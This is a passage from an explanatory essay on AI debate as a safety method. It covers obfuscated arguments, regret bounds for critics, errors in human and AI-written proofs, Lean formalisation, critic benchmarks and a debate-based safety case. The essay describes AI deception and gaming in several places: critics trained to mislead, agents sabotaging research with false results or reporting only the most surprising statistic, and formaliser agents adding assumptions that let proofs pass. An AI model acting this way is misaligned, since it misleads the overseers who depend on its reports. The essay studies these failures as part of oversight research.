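A useless critic can ruin training, as in this example. The generator answers the same yes-or-no question in every round and can use one of two arguments. If it uses the strong argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the critic replies, but if it uses the weak one, the critic's reply alone determines the verdict. The debaters don't know which argument is strong or which answer is correct, so the generator picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination after a loss.

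If the critic always replies in the way that goes against the generator, the generator tries an average of 1.5 wrong combinations before finding the right one and keeping it. But if the critic always replies in the way that supports the generator, then with probability 1/4 the generator starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins every round, and never changes. Over T rounds, it therefore makes at least T/4 mistakes on average.

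The usual measure counts a critic's losses in the worst case, where the generator always has the correct answer and a strong argument. Every critic loses every round in that case, so this critic scores the same as any other. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only a critic's regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the generator's mistakes never exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

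Minimising regret doesn't always lead debaters to the correct answers. In another example, the judge always rules correctly on one special question, whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is "no", but for each of them the generator has to choose between two arguments. The right choice varies without any pattern, and the wrong one lets the critic win. Debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake, because they learn the special question's answer from a single verdict. Debaters that compete, each minimising its worst-case regret, can be wrong in half of all rounds. The generator may lose half of the debates on the other questions whatever it does, so its worst-case regret is no higher if it also keeps guessing on the special question.

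The example is artificial, since any generator that learned from its losses would soon get the special question right. It shows only that minimising worst-case regret is too weak a goal, not that competition prevents learning. Lechner and colleagues nevertheless suggest that training cooperating debaters is a promising and neglected idea. A trainer who tried it would first have to find a reward, because their cooperating debaters aim to make as few mistakes as possible and nobody in the model observes the mistakes.

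Their results on judging errors are more worrying for joint training. If a learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels cause little more than k extra mistakes. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdicts, and k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is here the number of mistakes it would make with a perfect judge. If d is 20 and the judge errs 100 times, the learner could make on the order of 2,000 mistakes instead of a little over 100. A randomised strategy for cooperating debaters keeps the average number of mistakes below 16 × k × d, so the upper and lower bounds are both proportional to k × d.

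A small example shows how judging errors can make verdicts useless. Each question has four possible exchanges of arguments, and one of them, which the debaters can't identify, leads even a sound judge to the wrong verdict. Without judging errors, suitable cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge also rules wrongly in a third of the rounds, chosen at random, the chance of a wrong verdict becomes 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then carry no information, and every strategy makes at least 150 mistakes on average over 300 rounds.

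This theory ignores limits on computation. Its debaters can consider every possible judge and exchange, so they never encounter a flaw of kind (c). Lechner and colleagues focus on learning because they expect AI systems' advantage over people to come mainly from what the systems have learned, not from solving the hardest computational problems.

### What defenders of joint training can reply

A false argument that survives a trained critic may also be harder to construct than a correct solution, in which case training would favour the correct solution. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes mentioned its instructions in the solution. Training overrode the instruction, and the generator reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without it. The researchers suggest that solving the problem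 was the easier way to win.

Whether that holds depends on how often the generator can solve the problem. If it succeeds three times out of four, honesty earns more reward unless false arguments pass more than three quarters of the time. If it succeeds only once in twenty attempts, a false argument that passes one time in ten earns twice as much reward. The 2020 recipe is also easy to follow, as the two-line argument about RSA-2048 shows. In the same experiment, training failed to correct a critic instructed to mislead. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing it.

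Critics can also use tools. A critic that runs code or a solver finds many flaws it would miss by reading, so some flaws of kind (b) become easy to find. The generator can use the same tools, though, and will come to rely on arguments whose flaws the tools can't find. A proof checker is different because it puts the work on the generator. A generator that claims RSA-2048 has no factor below X would have to supply a proof that the checker accepts. If the claim is false, no such proof exists, so the critic doesn't have to find the factor. But an honest generator has to formalise its arguments too, and few arguments outside mathematics can be formalised.

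The sampling debate is the most complete answer. Its rules make honest play the best strategy for both sides, so much less depends on joint training. But this guarantee covers only stable arguments and assumes that the generator already knows how people would judge the leaves. Lechner and colleagues show that this can be hard to learn from verdicts. The critics in Kenton's and Shao's experiments wrote free-form objections, so neither experiment tested the sampling debate's rules.

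## Do such flaws occur in practice?

The training experiments used arguments short enough for one person to read in full. Mathematicians have published much longer ones for over a century, and in 2026 AI companies began releasing hundreds of them. Checkers have missed errors in arguments from both sources. They may have lacked skill (kind (a)) or time (kind (b)), or faced a flaw that no comparable checker could find (kind (c)). The errors on record look like kinds (a) and (b), partly because an error is recorded only when somebody finds it.

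### Errors that mathematicians missed for years

Barnes and Christiano mention in passing that people have believed wrong proofs for years. A famous example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the proof was wrong.

Kempe's hardest case was a country with five neighbours, two of them blue and the others red, green and yellow. To free blue, he swapped blue and yellow throughout a connected region around one blue neighbour, and blue and green throughout a region around the other. Each swap is valid on its own, but the two regions can border each other, and then a yellow country in one and an adjacent green country in the other may both turn blue. Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method fails.

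A reader who has Heawood's map can confirm the failure in minutes. The flaw probably lasted eleven years because nobody had tried the right map, which makes it kind (a). Kempe's proof also falls outside the strict definition of an obfuscated argument, because its conclusion was true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to check the many cases.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his errors in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992 and 1993, which several groups studied in seminars and used in their work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on it while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he couldn't save the lemma as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for all the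 applications. He thought readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it looks like other arguments known to be correct. This error is also of kind (a), since carefully checking the steps was enough to find it.

Voevodsky's other error is much closer to the situation in a debate. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in homotopy theory, a branch of the study of shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true, but he couldn't show where their proof went wrong, so readers could not tell whether the mistake was in the proof or in Simpson's argument. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

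For fifteen years Simpson was in the position of an honest critic who knows that a conclusion is false but can't find the false step. Other researchers avoided the theorem, but nobody pressed the authors about it. Still, the proof was a journal article of ordinary length, and a determined specialist could have checked it line by line, so the flaw was probably of kind (a) or (b).

How long an error lasts is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to find, unless we know how hard people looked. A list of famous errors also could not include one of kind (c), because the affected theorem would still be in the literature, either accepted or distrusted by some specialist who cannot say why.

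### Errors in AI-written proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have been formalised in Lean, so that a computer can check them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

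OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A wrong sign can invalidate a long conjunctive proof, but anyone who redoes the line will see it, so an error like this one, found within a day, is not of kind (c).

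Few people have checked the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. A manuscript may have no reported errors only because nobody has read it.

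Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports more thorough checks with OSVerify, a tool from his own research group. One AI agent breaks a proof into pieces and proposes errors, and another classifies each one as unreal, minor or substantial. Liu's group ran the tool on eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems, and it found a non-trivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

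Liu also describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the proof, even though it was running the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another AI-assisted manuscript, OSVerify caught a major error and a model repaired the proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the repaired proof.

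An older model found the flaw when set to look at one piece of the proof at a time, so the flaw was of kind (a) or (b). The twelve failed rounds could easily have been mistaken for evidence that it was infeasible to find. Liu selected these successes to illustrate his own group's tool, so they don't show how many errors the tool missed.

Writing a proof out in Lean can have the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol worked day and night for eight days to formalise *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). By the second day it had found gaps in two of the arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and it later repaired them. An informal reviewer can pass over a plausible step, but Lean won't accept the proof until someone has filled the step in.

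This also works on papers written by people. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that combines Lean with language models and tests it on three published statistics papers whose errors were known from corrections. In each case, the system located the error at the step identified in the correction. One paper contained a false statement, for which the system found a counterexample. The other two had gaps in the proofs of true theorems. In one, the proof of a lemma used a condition that the lemma did not assume.

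*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalised a much harder argument, which supports a theorem about what a checker can learn by questioning provers that share quantum entanglement. By June 2026 the team had written 25 notes on suspected gaps and resolved them all. Five led to corrected error bounds and two to corrected conditions in the main theorem.

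### Complaints that name no step

Some doubts about AI-written proofs remain open because the critic hasn't pointed to an error. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's most prominent results. She writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite as a proof without a full expert audit. The remark she quotes doesn't mention a faulty step, so a judge can't tell from it whether the model detected a problem in this proof or objects to long AI-written papers in general.

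A human reviewer had a more specific complaint of this sort about a geometry proof, one of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. But the reviewer of the geometry proof asked for major revision, because several steps were too compressed for anyone to check completely. The reviewer gave no counterexample, and another reviewer of the same proof asked only for minor revision. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the proof as incompletely verified, and consider it misleading to call it either disproved or fully verified.

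They also report a complaint that did name a step and turned out to be wrong. An early audit claimed that one proof confused the probability of failure with the probability of success. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar that marked a symbol as the probability of failure. The objection was right about the altered formula, which has a counterexample, but the formula in the paper was correct. One look at the original page settled the dispute. By contrast, the complaint about the compressed steps will stay open until someone writes the steps out.

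The largest unsettled case is OpenAI's 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the standard account of particle physics. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI left a committee of five physicists to decide when to release the proof. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a highly critical blog post, reports that the manuscript is now public. The committee's assessments of the central part mainly check that the Lean version matches the claims in ordinary language, and its assessments of two further parts are very incomplete. Nobody can yet say whether those parts contain a flaw, or what kind.

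### What a Lean proof leaves to check

Lean checks every step of a proof and rejects any false one, so a long conjunctive proof is no harder to trust than a short one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it as a Lean formalisation. Liu gives its reported length as about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read.

A Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing. In one of OpenAI's manuscripts, a geometric object is required to be two-dimensional, but according to *LeanReviewBench* (2026) the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. For OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code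 does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs.

Mismatches are common even when people are careful. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team wrote 50 theorems from a leading journal in Lean by hand, reviewed them, and then had AI models audit the result. The audit found mistakes in the team's translation of 11 papers. It also found that another seven papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

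A careful reader could find all of these errors. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites an argument by Kallel and El Louadi that the statements a person has to audit are a small fraction of a machine-checked proof. Formalising a proof therefore lets a reader closely check a few definitions and statements instead of searching thousands of steps. But formalising takes work, and OpenAI had not done it for more than half of its main results.

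### How often critics locate a known error

The cases so far show that critics miss errors that others can find, but not how often. Two benchmarks measure this for critics that receive no further training.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by three leading models to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. By Liu's count, 163 of the solutions are flawed. Pandit and colleagues asked 29 critics to name the first wrong step in each solution, or to report that there was none.

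GPT-5 did best, averaging 70.6 per cent across sound and flawed solutions. Two averages in the results together imply that it was right about roughly 63 per cent of one group and 79 per cent of the other, but they don't show which was which. When it only had to judge whether a solution contained an error anywhere, GPT-5 averaged 89.7 per cent. It was therefore much better at detecting that an error existed than at locating the first one, even in solutions that average nine steps. Weaker critics approved nearly everything. The averages for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the sound solutions and located the first error in about 1 per cent of the flawed ones.

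Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested newer critics on harder material, mostly university mathematics up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Experts marked the fatal error in each flawed proof in a set of 888 written by models. A critic then had to judge each proof and explain its verdict, and another model compared the explanation with the experts' analysis. These comparisons agreed with human assessments 96.7 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for five of the critics.

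| Critic | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason. In a debate, a judge who asked to see the flaw would often have ruled against GPT-5.5 in those cases, even though it was right that the proof was flawed. The two critics that rejected the most flawed proofs also rejected more than a fifth of the sound ones. If 10 proofs in 100 were flawed, GPT-5.5 would reject about 7 of the flawed proofs and 19 of the sound ones.

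These rates are probably worse than they would be for an average set of proofs, because Kong and colleagues dropped the obvious cases and kept proofs on which a smaller model gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly.

Critics catch many of the flaws they would otherwise miss when they have more time or a better procedure. Liu reports the share of flawed proofs a critic catches when it may reject at most 5 per cent of the sound ones. The hardest test set came from 20 research problems and contained 59 flawed proofs and 35 sound ones. The critic was always gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model chosen to imitate problems at the edge of a critic's ability. With one judgement per proof, it could stay within the 5 per cent limit only by accepting every proof. Combining 16 judgements by vote caught 35.9 per cent of the flawed proofs. OSVerify caught 58.0 per cent, and training the agent that validates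 errors raised this to 62.3 per cent. OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same amount of computing.

With only 35 sound proofs, the 5 per cent limit allows fewer than two false rejections, so the exact figures are fragile. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on two other test sets, including Hard2Verify. The main difference was that training the validating agent slightly reduced the share caught on Hard2Verify, from 84.7 to 83.2 per cent. The underlying model stayed the same, so the flaws that a single judgement missed but voting or OSVerify caught were of kind (a) or (b). The flaws that remain uncaught could be of any kind for that model.

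However, none of the labelled flaws can be of kind (c) for a human expert, because annotators label only the flaws they find. A proof whose flaw no annotator could find would count as sound. Better benchmarks of this design will measure skill and budget more precisely, but they can't reveal obfuscated arguments.

The scores also don't carry over to much longer texts. A critic that wrongly objects to one sound step in 100, independently each time, would raise a false alarm on 9 per cent of sound nine-step solutions but 95 per cent of sound 300-step arguments. To keep false alarms rare in the longer arguments, it would have to object far less readily, and would miss more real errors. Scores also fall on harder problems, even when the length doesn't change much. One open model trained to grade individual steps scored 78.3 on an older, easier benchmark and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. All these measurements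 concern mathematics, not code.

### What debates between fixed models tested

Many debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of several thousand words. The debaters have the text and the judge does not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the 2023 study that found no significant problem with obfuscated arguments, had people debate such questions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

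This setup imitates a judge who knows less than the debaters, but not debaters who lack computing power. Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned his ship. The dishonest debater quotes a line in which the captain says he was ill, and the honest debater quotes a later line in which he admits that he was lying. To find the later line, the honest debater only has to reread the story, which takes a language model seconds. A debater may still overlook the line, which would be a flaw of kind (a), but a model can find it by checking every sentence in a story of that length.

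The good results on QuALITY are evidence that debate can give a judge information the judge lacks. They provide almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments, whose absence from the 2023 study is expected given the task. The same applies to mathematics debates in which the judge rules on a final answer, since the critic can solve the problem again.

Fixed debaters also have little reason to discover the trick, because no training rewards them for false arguments that the critic fails to answer.

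None of these experiments deliberately gave a critic an argument that it knew to be wrong but could not fault. The physics debates of 2020 come closest, but people wrote those arguments and nobody counted the results. A test with models would need flaws that the experimenter can locate and the critic can't. The experimenter could run a long calculation in advance and record its intermediate results. A generator that hasn't seen the record would then argue for a wrong final result, supporting it with guesses about the intermediate ones. The experimenter would know which guesses were false, and could mix these arguments with sound ones of the same length to see whether any judge can tell them apart. Giving the critic ten and then a hundred times the computing would show how many of the flaws were only of kind (b).

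## What can a judge do when no critic can find the flaw?

When a critic has searched a long argument and found no flaw, or insists that something is wrong but can't say what, the judge still has to give a verdict. Barnes hoped for debate rules that would reveal whether a flaw would be easy to find if there was one. Without such rules, the judge can demand a proof that a computer checks, reject arguments that depend on a few steps, rely on what the model has learned from data instead of on its argument, or accept some wrong verdicts and limit the harm they do.

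### Demanding a proof that a computer can check

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel makes the final check, so a user who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof.

An obfuscated argument can't pass this check because a false line has no proof, so the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. An honest debater who relies on Fermat's test only has to prove once that the test works, and can then apply it to any number.

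The length of the proof hardly matters to the judge. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. When Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair, and his published version was 129 pages long. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and Lean has checked them all.

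### What the checker leaves open

Someone still has to establish that the formal statement means what the generator claimed in ordinary language, as the mismatches in OpenAI's manuscripts show. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is short and Lean's main community library, Mathlib, already contained it. A program confirmed that the two versions matched.

Most results have no such reference version. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean. Lean accepted all 20 translations. Four experts, two per paper, then compared the 494 formal statements with the papers and found that 21 differed in meaning. The 21 came from seven papers, and in the worst case a quarter of a paper's statements were mistranslated.

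Some of these errors probably arose because the agents could add an assumption that seemed to be missing when they repeatedly failed to prove a statement. Sometimes the paper did make that assumption on another page, but in one bad case the agents assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish. Suppose a paper claims that a procedure always settles to a final value, and the hard part is showing that its values never grow without limit. A formal version that assumes this is much easier to prove, and Lean will accept the proof.

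Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, point out that no program can settle whether a formal statement matches an informal one, because the informal one is in ordinary language. Their system reduces the risk of a mismatch in two ways. It tries to prove familiar facts about each new definition. If it can't prove that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, for example, its definition of distance is probably wrong. It also has a model translate the Lean code back into English and compares the result with the original. These checks catch honest mistakes, but a generator trained to get past them might still learn to write statements that look right and claim slightly less than the original.

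Even so, the judge now has much less to check. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, estimate that a person has to review a few dozen lines of definitions and final statements per publication. People still have to do that review. *EconCSLib* (2026), which formalizes 24 economics and computation papers in nearly a million lines of Lean, had passed Lean's check by July 2026, but people had not yet checked its statements.

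The judge should also look at the axioms. Soltani Moakhar's system doesn't prove results that a paper cites from earlier work. It normally enters them as axioms, so it would miss an error in the earlier work. Two of the seven papers it formalised needed no extra axioms. The list of axioms can also expose tricks like the one in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which used a bug outside the kernel, since fixed, to make a bogus proof look checked.

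### Separating the mathematics from the evidence

Many claims have no formal version. Lean has no definition of a badly designed study or a fair contract. A generator could declare "this study is well designed" as an axiom and derive its conclusion from that, but the judge would then have to assess the axiom by other means.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' idea of using Lean only for the mathematical subclaims would fit this division, and the sensitivity ρ shows how much it could help. Suppose a report's conclusion needs every step of a 100-step derivation to be right, and also needs most of 99 papers to support an assumption, of which the generator says that 66 do. When two separate parts must both hold, their sensitivities add up, so ρ is 100 + 3.9, and a critic that samples one subclaim is guaranteed only about one chance in 104 of picking a false one. Checking the derivation in Lean would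 reduce ρ to 3.9.

If the generator proves the derivation in Lean, a single subclaim replaces the 100 steps, that the formal statement means the same thing as the claim in the report. ρ is then 1 + 3.9 = 4.9, and the critic's chance is about one in five.

Even if both parts are sound, the theorem may not apply to the data. For example, it may assume that the observations are independent when the data come from several members of the same families. Lean would still accept the theorem, and the critic might find nothing wrong with any of the papers. The debaters therefore have to include a separate subclaim that the theorem applies to these data.

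### The price of formal proof in 2026

Gloeckle and colleagues, at Meta, used a system of AI agents to formalise a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in one week. They chose a book with complete proofs and few outside references. The work cost about $100,000, or $200 a page, which they estimate is no more than the salaries for a team of human experts. Bai and colleagues first built a library of background results, and their agents then used an average of 111 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per paper. Anthropic's proof took about six billion output tokens. Competition problems cost far less, about $5 each in the tests of Soltani Moakhar and colleagues.

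These prices are low for one important theorem, but training needs many verdicts. At $200 a page, formalising 10,000 ten-page arguments would cost $20 million, whereas 10,000 competition problems would cost $50,000. Gloeckle and colleagues expect large savings even without better models, so the $20 million figure may soon be too high.

### Refusing arguments that hang on a few steps

Prover-estimator debate and the sampling debate reject every argument of this kind, even if its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

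The limit on ρ restricts ordinary mathematical proofs most. If a proof needs every step, its ρ equals the number of steps, so a limit of 4 rules out splitting it into more than four. A generator could stay within the limit by dividing a proof of about 1,000 steps into four parts, each of those into four, and so on for five levels. But a critic would then catch a single false step in only one debate out of 1,024. It would need about 3,100 debates for a 95 per cent chance of finding the step, so reading the whole proof would be quicker. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and the computing needed to verify them.

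A judge can read all of a ten-page proof, but doing the same for OpenAI's 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory is much harder. If the manuscript has 20 steps a page and each step takes 16 minutes, the rate at which experts graded the competition solutions in Hard2Verify, reading it would take about 6,100 hours, or some three years of full-time work.

Refusing fragile arguments rules out some claims more than others. One failing input shows that a program has a bug, so an argument for that claim has a ρ of 1 and the judge accepts it. An argument that the program has no bugs may need every function to be right, in which case the judge refuses it. Similarly, the judge can learn from a model that a contract contains a bad clause, but usually can't learn that it contains none. Anyone deciding whether to sign the contract or run the program needs to know that it has no such flaws.

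The generator needs only one stable argument for each true claim. If it knows several arguments, training will push it towards the stable one, because the fragile ones lose on average. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a generator that supplies enough tests to make its claim likely even if the critic doubts each individual test. This works for behaviour that shows up often, but no realistic number of tests would reveal a fault that occurs on one input in 18 quintillion.

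If a claim has no stable argument, however, a model gets little reward for defending it, whether the claim is true or false. Training then does not reward the model for working out which it is.

### Trusting what the model has learned

Barnes and Christiano worked from the idea that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from many examples. A mechanic who recognises a worn bearing by its sound knows it in the second way. She could construct a long argument from the physics of vibration, but that would not be why she believes the bearing is worn, and she might not notice an error in it.

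For knowledge of this kind, Barnes and Christiano named "learning the prior" as one approach. It is an earlier name for imitative generalisation, in which people judge a model's general rules instead of its argument about a particular case. The method runs roughly as follows:

1. The model proposes a set of rules z, written in ordinary language, about some subject.
2. People estimate how plausible the rules are, leaving the data aside, and how well someone who believed them would have predicted cases with known answers.
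3. The trainer looks for the rules with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). The first term is the plausibility of the rules, and the sum measures how well they predict the known answers yᵢ to the questions xᵢ.
4. People use the winning rules to predict new cases, and a model learns to imitate their predictions.

Suppose the known cases are 1,000 studies that other researchers have tried to repeat. One rule says that studies with few participants fail more often. Another says that studies published in even-numbered months succeed more often and, by coincidence, it fits the data better by 5 points on the logarithmic scale. Ordinary training might adopt the second rule. But if people give the first rule a probability of one in ten and the second one in a million, the first scores about 6.5 points higher overall. (The logarithms are −2.3 and −13.8.)

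The judge doesn't need a long argument about each new study, which leaves debaters no long argument to hide a flaw in. But if z held everything that a capable model has learned about medicine, it might fill thousands of books, and people would need help from other models to judge whether the books were plausible. If that help took the form of a debate, obfuscated arguments could reappear.

In 2020 this was a direction for research, and Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theory would advance it better than experiments with people. Later work has mostly treated such knowledge as a limit on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* warns that some truths may be knowable only from many examples, and that turning such knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require very large trees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are closer to the original idea, since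 they hope to combine debate with features of other methods, including a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that weighs competing explanations by their probability.

For now, a judge who takes this route relies mainly on the model's record on questions with known answers, and that record may not carry over to others. Barnes and Christiano warned that when nobody knows the right answer, training is likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model believes.

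### Accepting some error

A judge may also accept that some obfuscated arguments will get through, as long as the damage stays small. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving describe what such a case would need for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends back a research paper, and starts afresh once the developers reset the datacentre. They mainly consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

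The developer has to defend four claims:

- Debate training has brought the models close to the best possible play.
- Models that play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- That share stays small while the system is in use.
- The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Obfuscated arguments could undermine the second claim. People can't check all the answers directly, so the sketch compares them with those of an imaginary process, M, that would write out every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every branch. The developer has to show that the trained system answers as M would, apart from small disturbances, and that M's answers remain true under those disturbances. The sketch treats obfuscated arguments as the main way the first condition could fail, so whichever debate rules the developer chooses, it requires a mathematical proof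 that they approximate M.

Buhl and her co-authors expected prover-estimator debate to supply this proof, but that work was unpublished at the time, and its main theorem later needed correction. The corrected theorem guarantees useful answers only for stable arguments. The second requirement, that M's answers survive small disturbances, is a stability condition, and the sketch has a blank where the evidence for it should go. Under the sketch, the protocol should return no answer where stability fails, which is a drawback for a developer who follows it.

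### Why cheap mistakes matter

The third and fourth claims assume that any single mistake does little harm. During use, a debate evaluates every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain the agent at regular intervals. The possible loss then depends on how much harm one bad decision can do and how many decisions the agent makes before the next update. The final claim depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take, assuming the worst about every error.

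Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 1 per cent of actions are bad on average, and sabotaging a paper takes at least 20 bad actions. If errors occur independently, about one run in 300 contains that many. But an agent that does nothing wrong in 99 runs and behaves badly throughout the hundredth also has an average error rate of 1 per cent. The sketch acknowledges that its calculation fails if separate runs can coordinate. It relies on the resets to prevent coordination and on continued training to keep the error rate down.

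As a further check, a copy of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it comes out as true in every debate. This works well against flaws that each debate has a fair chance of exposing. If each debate has a one in 256 chance of exposing a flaw, 1,000 debates have a 98 per cent chance of exposing it, but if each has a one in 10,000 chance, 1,000 debates have less than a 10 per cent chance.

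When one error can be catastrophic, the third and fourth claims fail because retraining comes too late. One idea in the sketch is to run debates on possible actions before the agent takes any. Buhl and her co-authors think this would help but would not be enough. They expect the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes, and they did not think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with the methods of 2025.

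### Which response suits which task

| Task | Machine-checked proof | Refusing fragile arguments | Trusting what the model has learned | Accepting some error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | The best fit, if a person reads the statement | Rejects most long proofs | Can suggest which conjectures are worth trying to prove | Tolerable if other mathematicians will check the result before using it |
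| Code | Works where a specification covers the behaviour that matters | Accepts bug reports and evidence from many tests, but no assurance against rare faults | Can suggest where to look for bugs | Suits software that people can restore to an earlier version |
| Empirical research | Covers the statistical derivations | A good fit where many independent studies bear on the question | Can help to judge how well someone designed a study | Tolerable if others repeat the work before acting on it |
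| Advice on plans | Covers very little | Rejects plans that one wrong assumption can ruin | Matches how experts judge plans, but is the least developed | Suits plans made of small, reversible steps |

None of the first three responses deals well with selective reporting in empirical research. Li and colleagues mention an agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then reports the most surprising one. Every number in the report may be correct, and the derivation may pass Lean's check, but the agent has left out its other calculations. A critic that samples only the reported evidence will not find this omission, so the judge needs a record of everything the agent ran.

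Advice on plans is the hardest case. The safety case sketch says that research taste and plans may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument, even within AI research. Barnes and Christiano wanted a model that recommends a plan because of its expected consequences to list those consequences. If people carry out the plan in stages, they can check the predictions for each stage before starting the next. If the plan is a single irreversible step, the judge has only the model's argument and its record on other questions.
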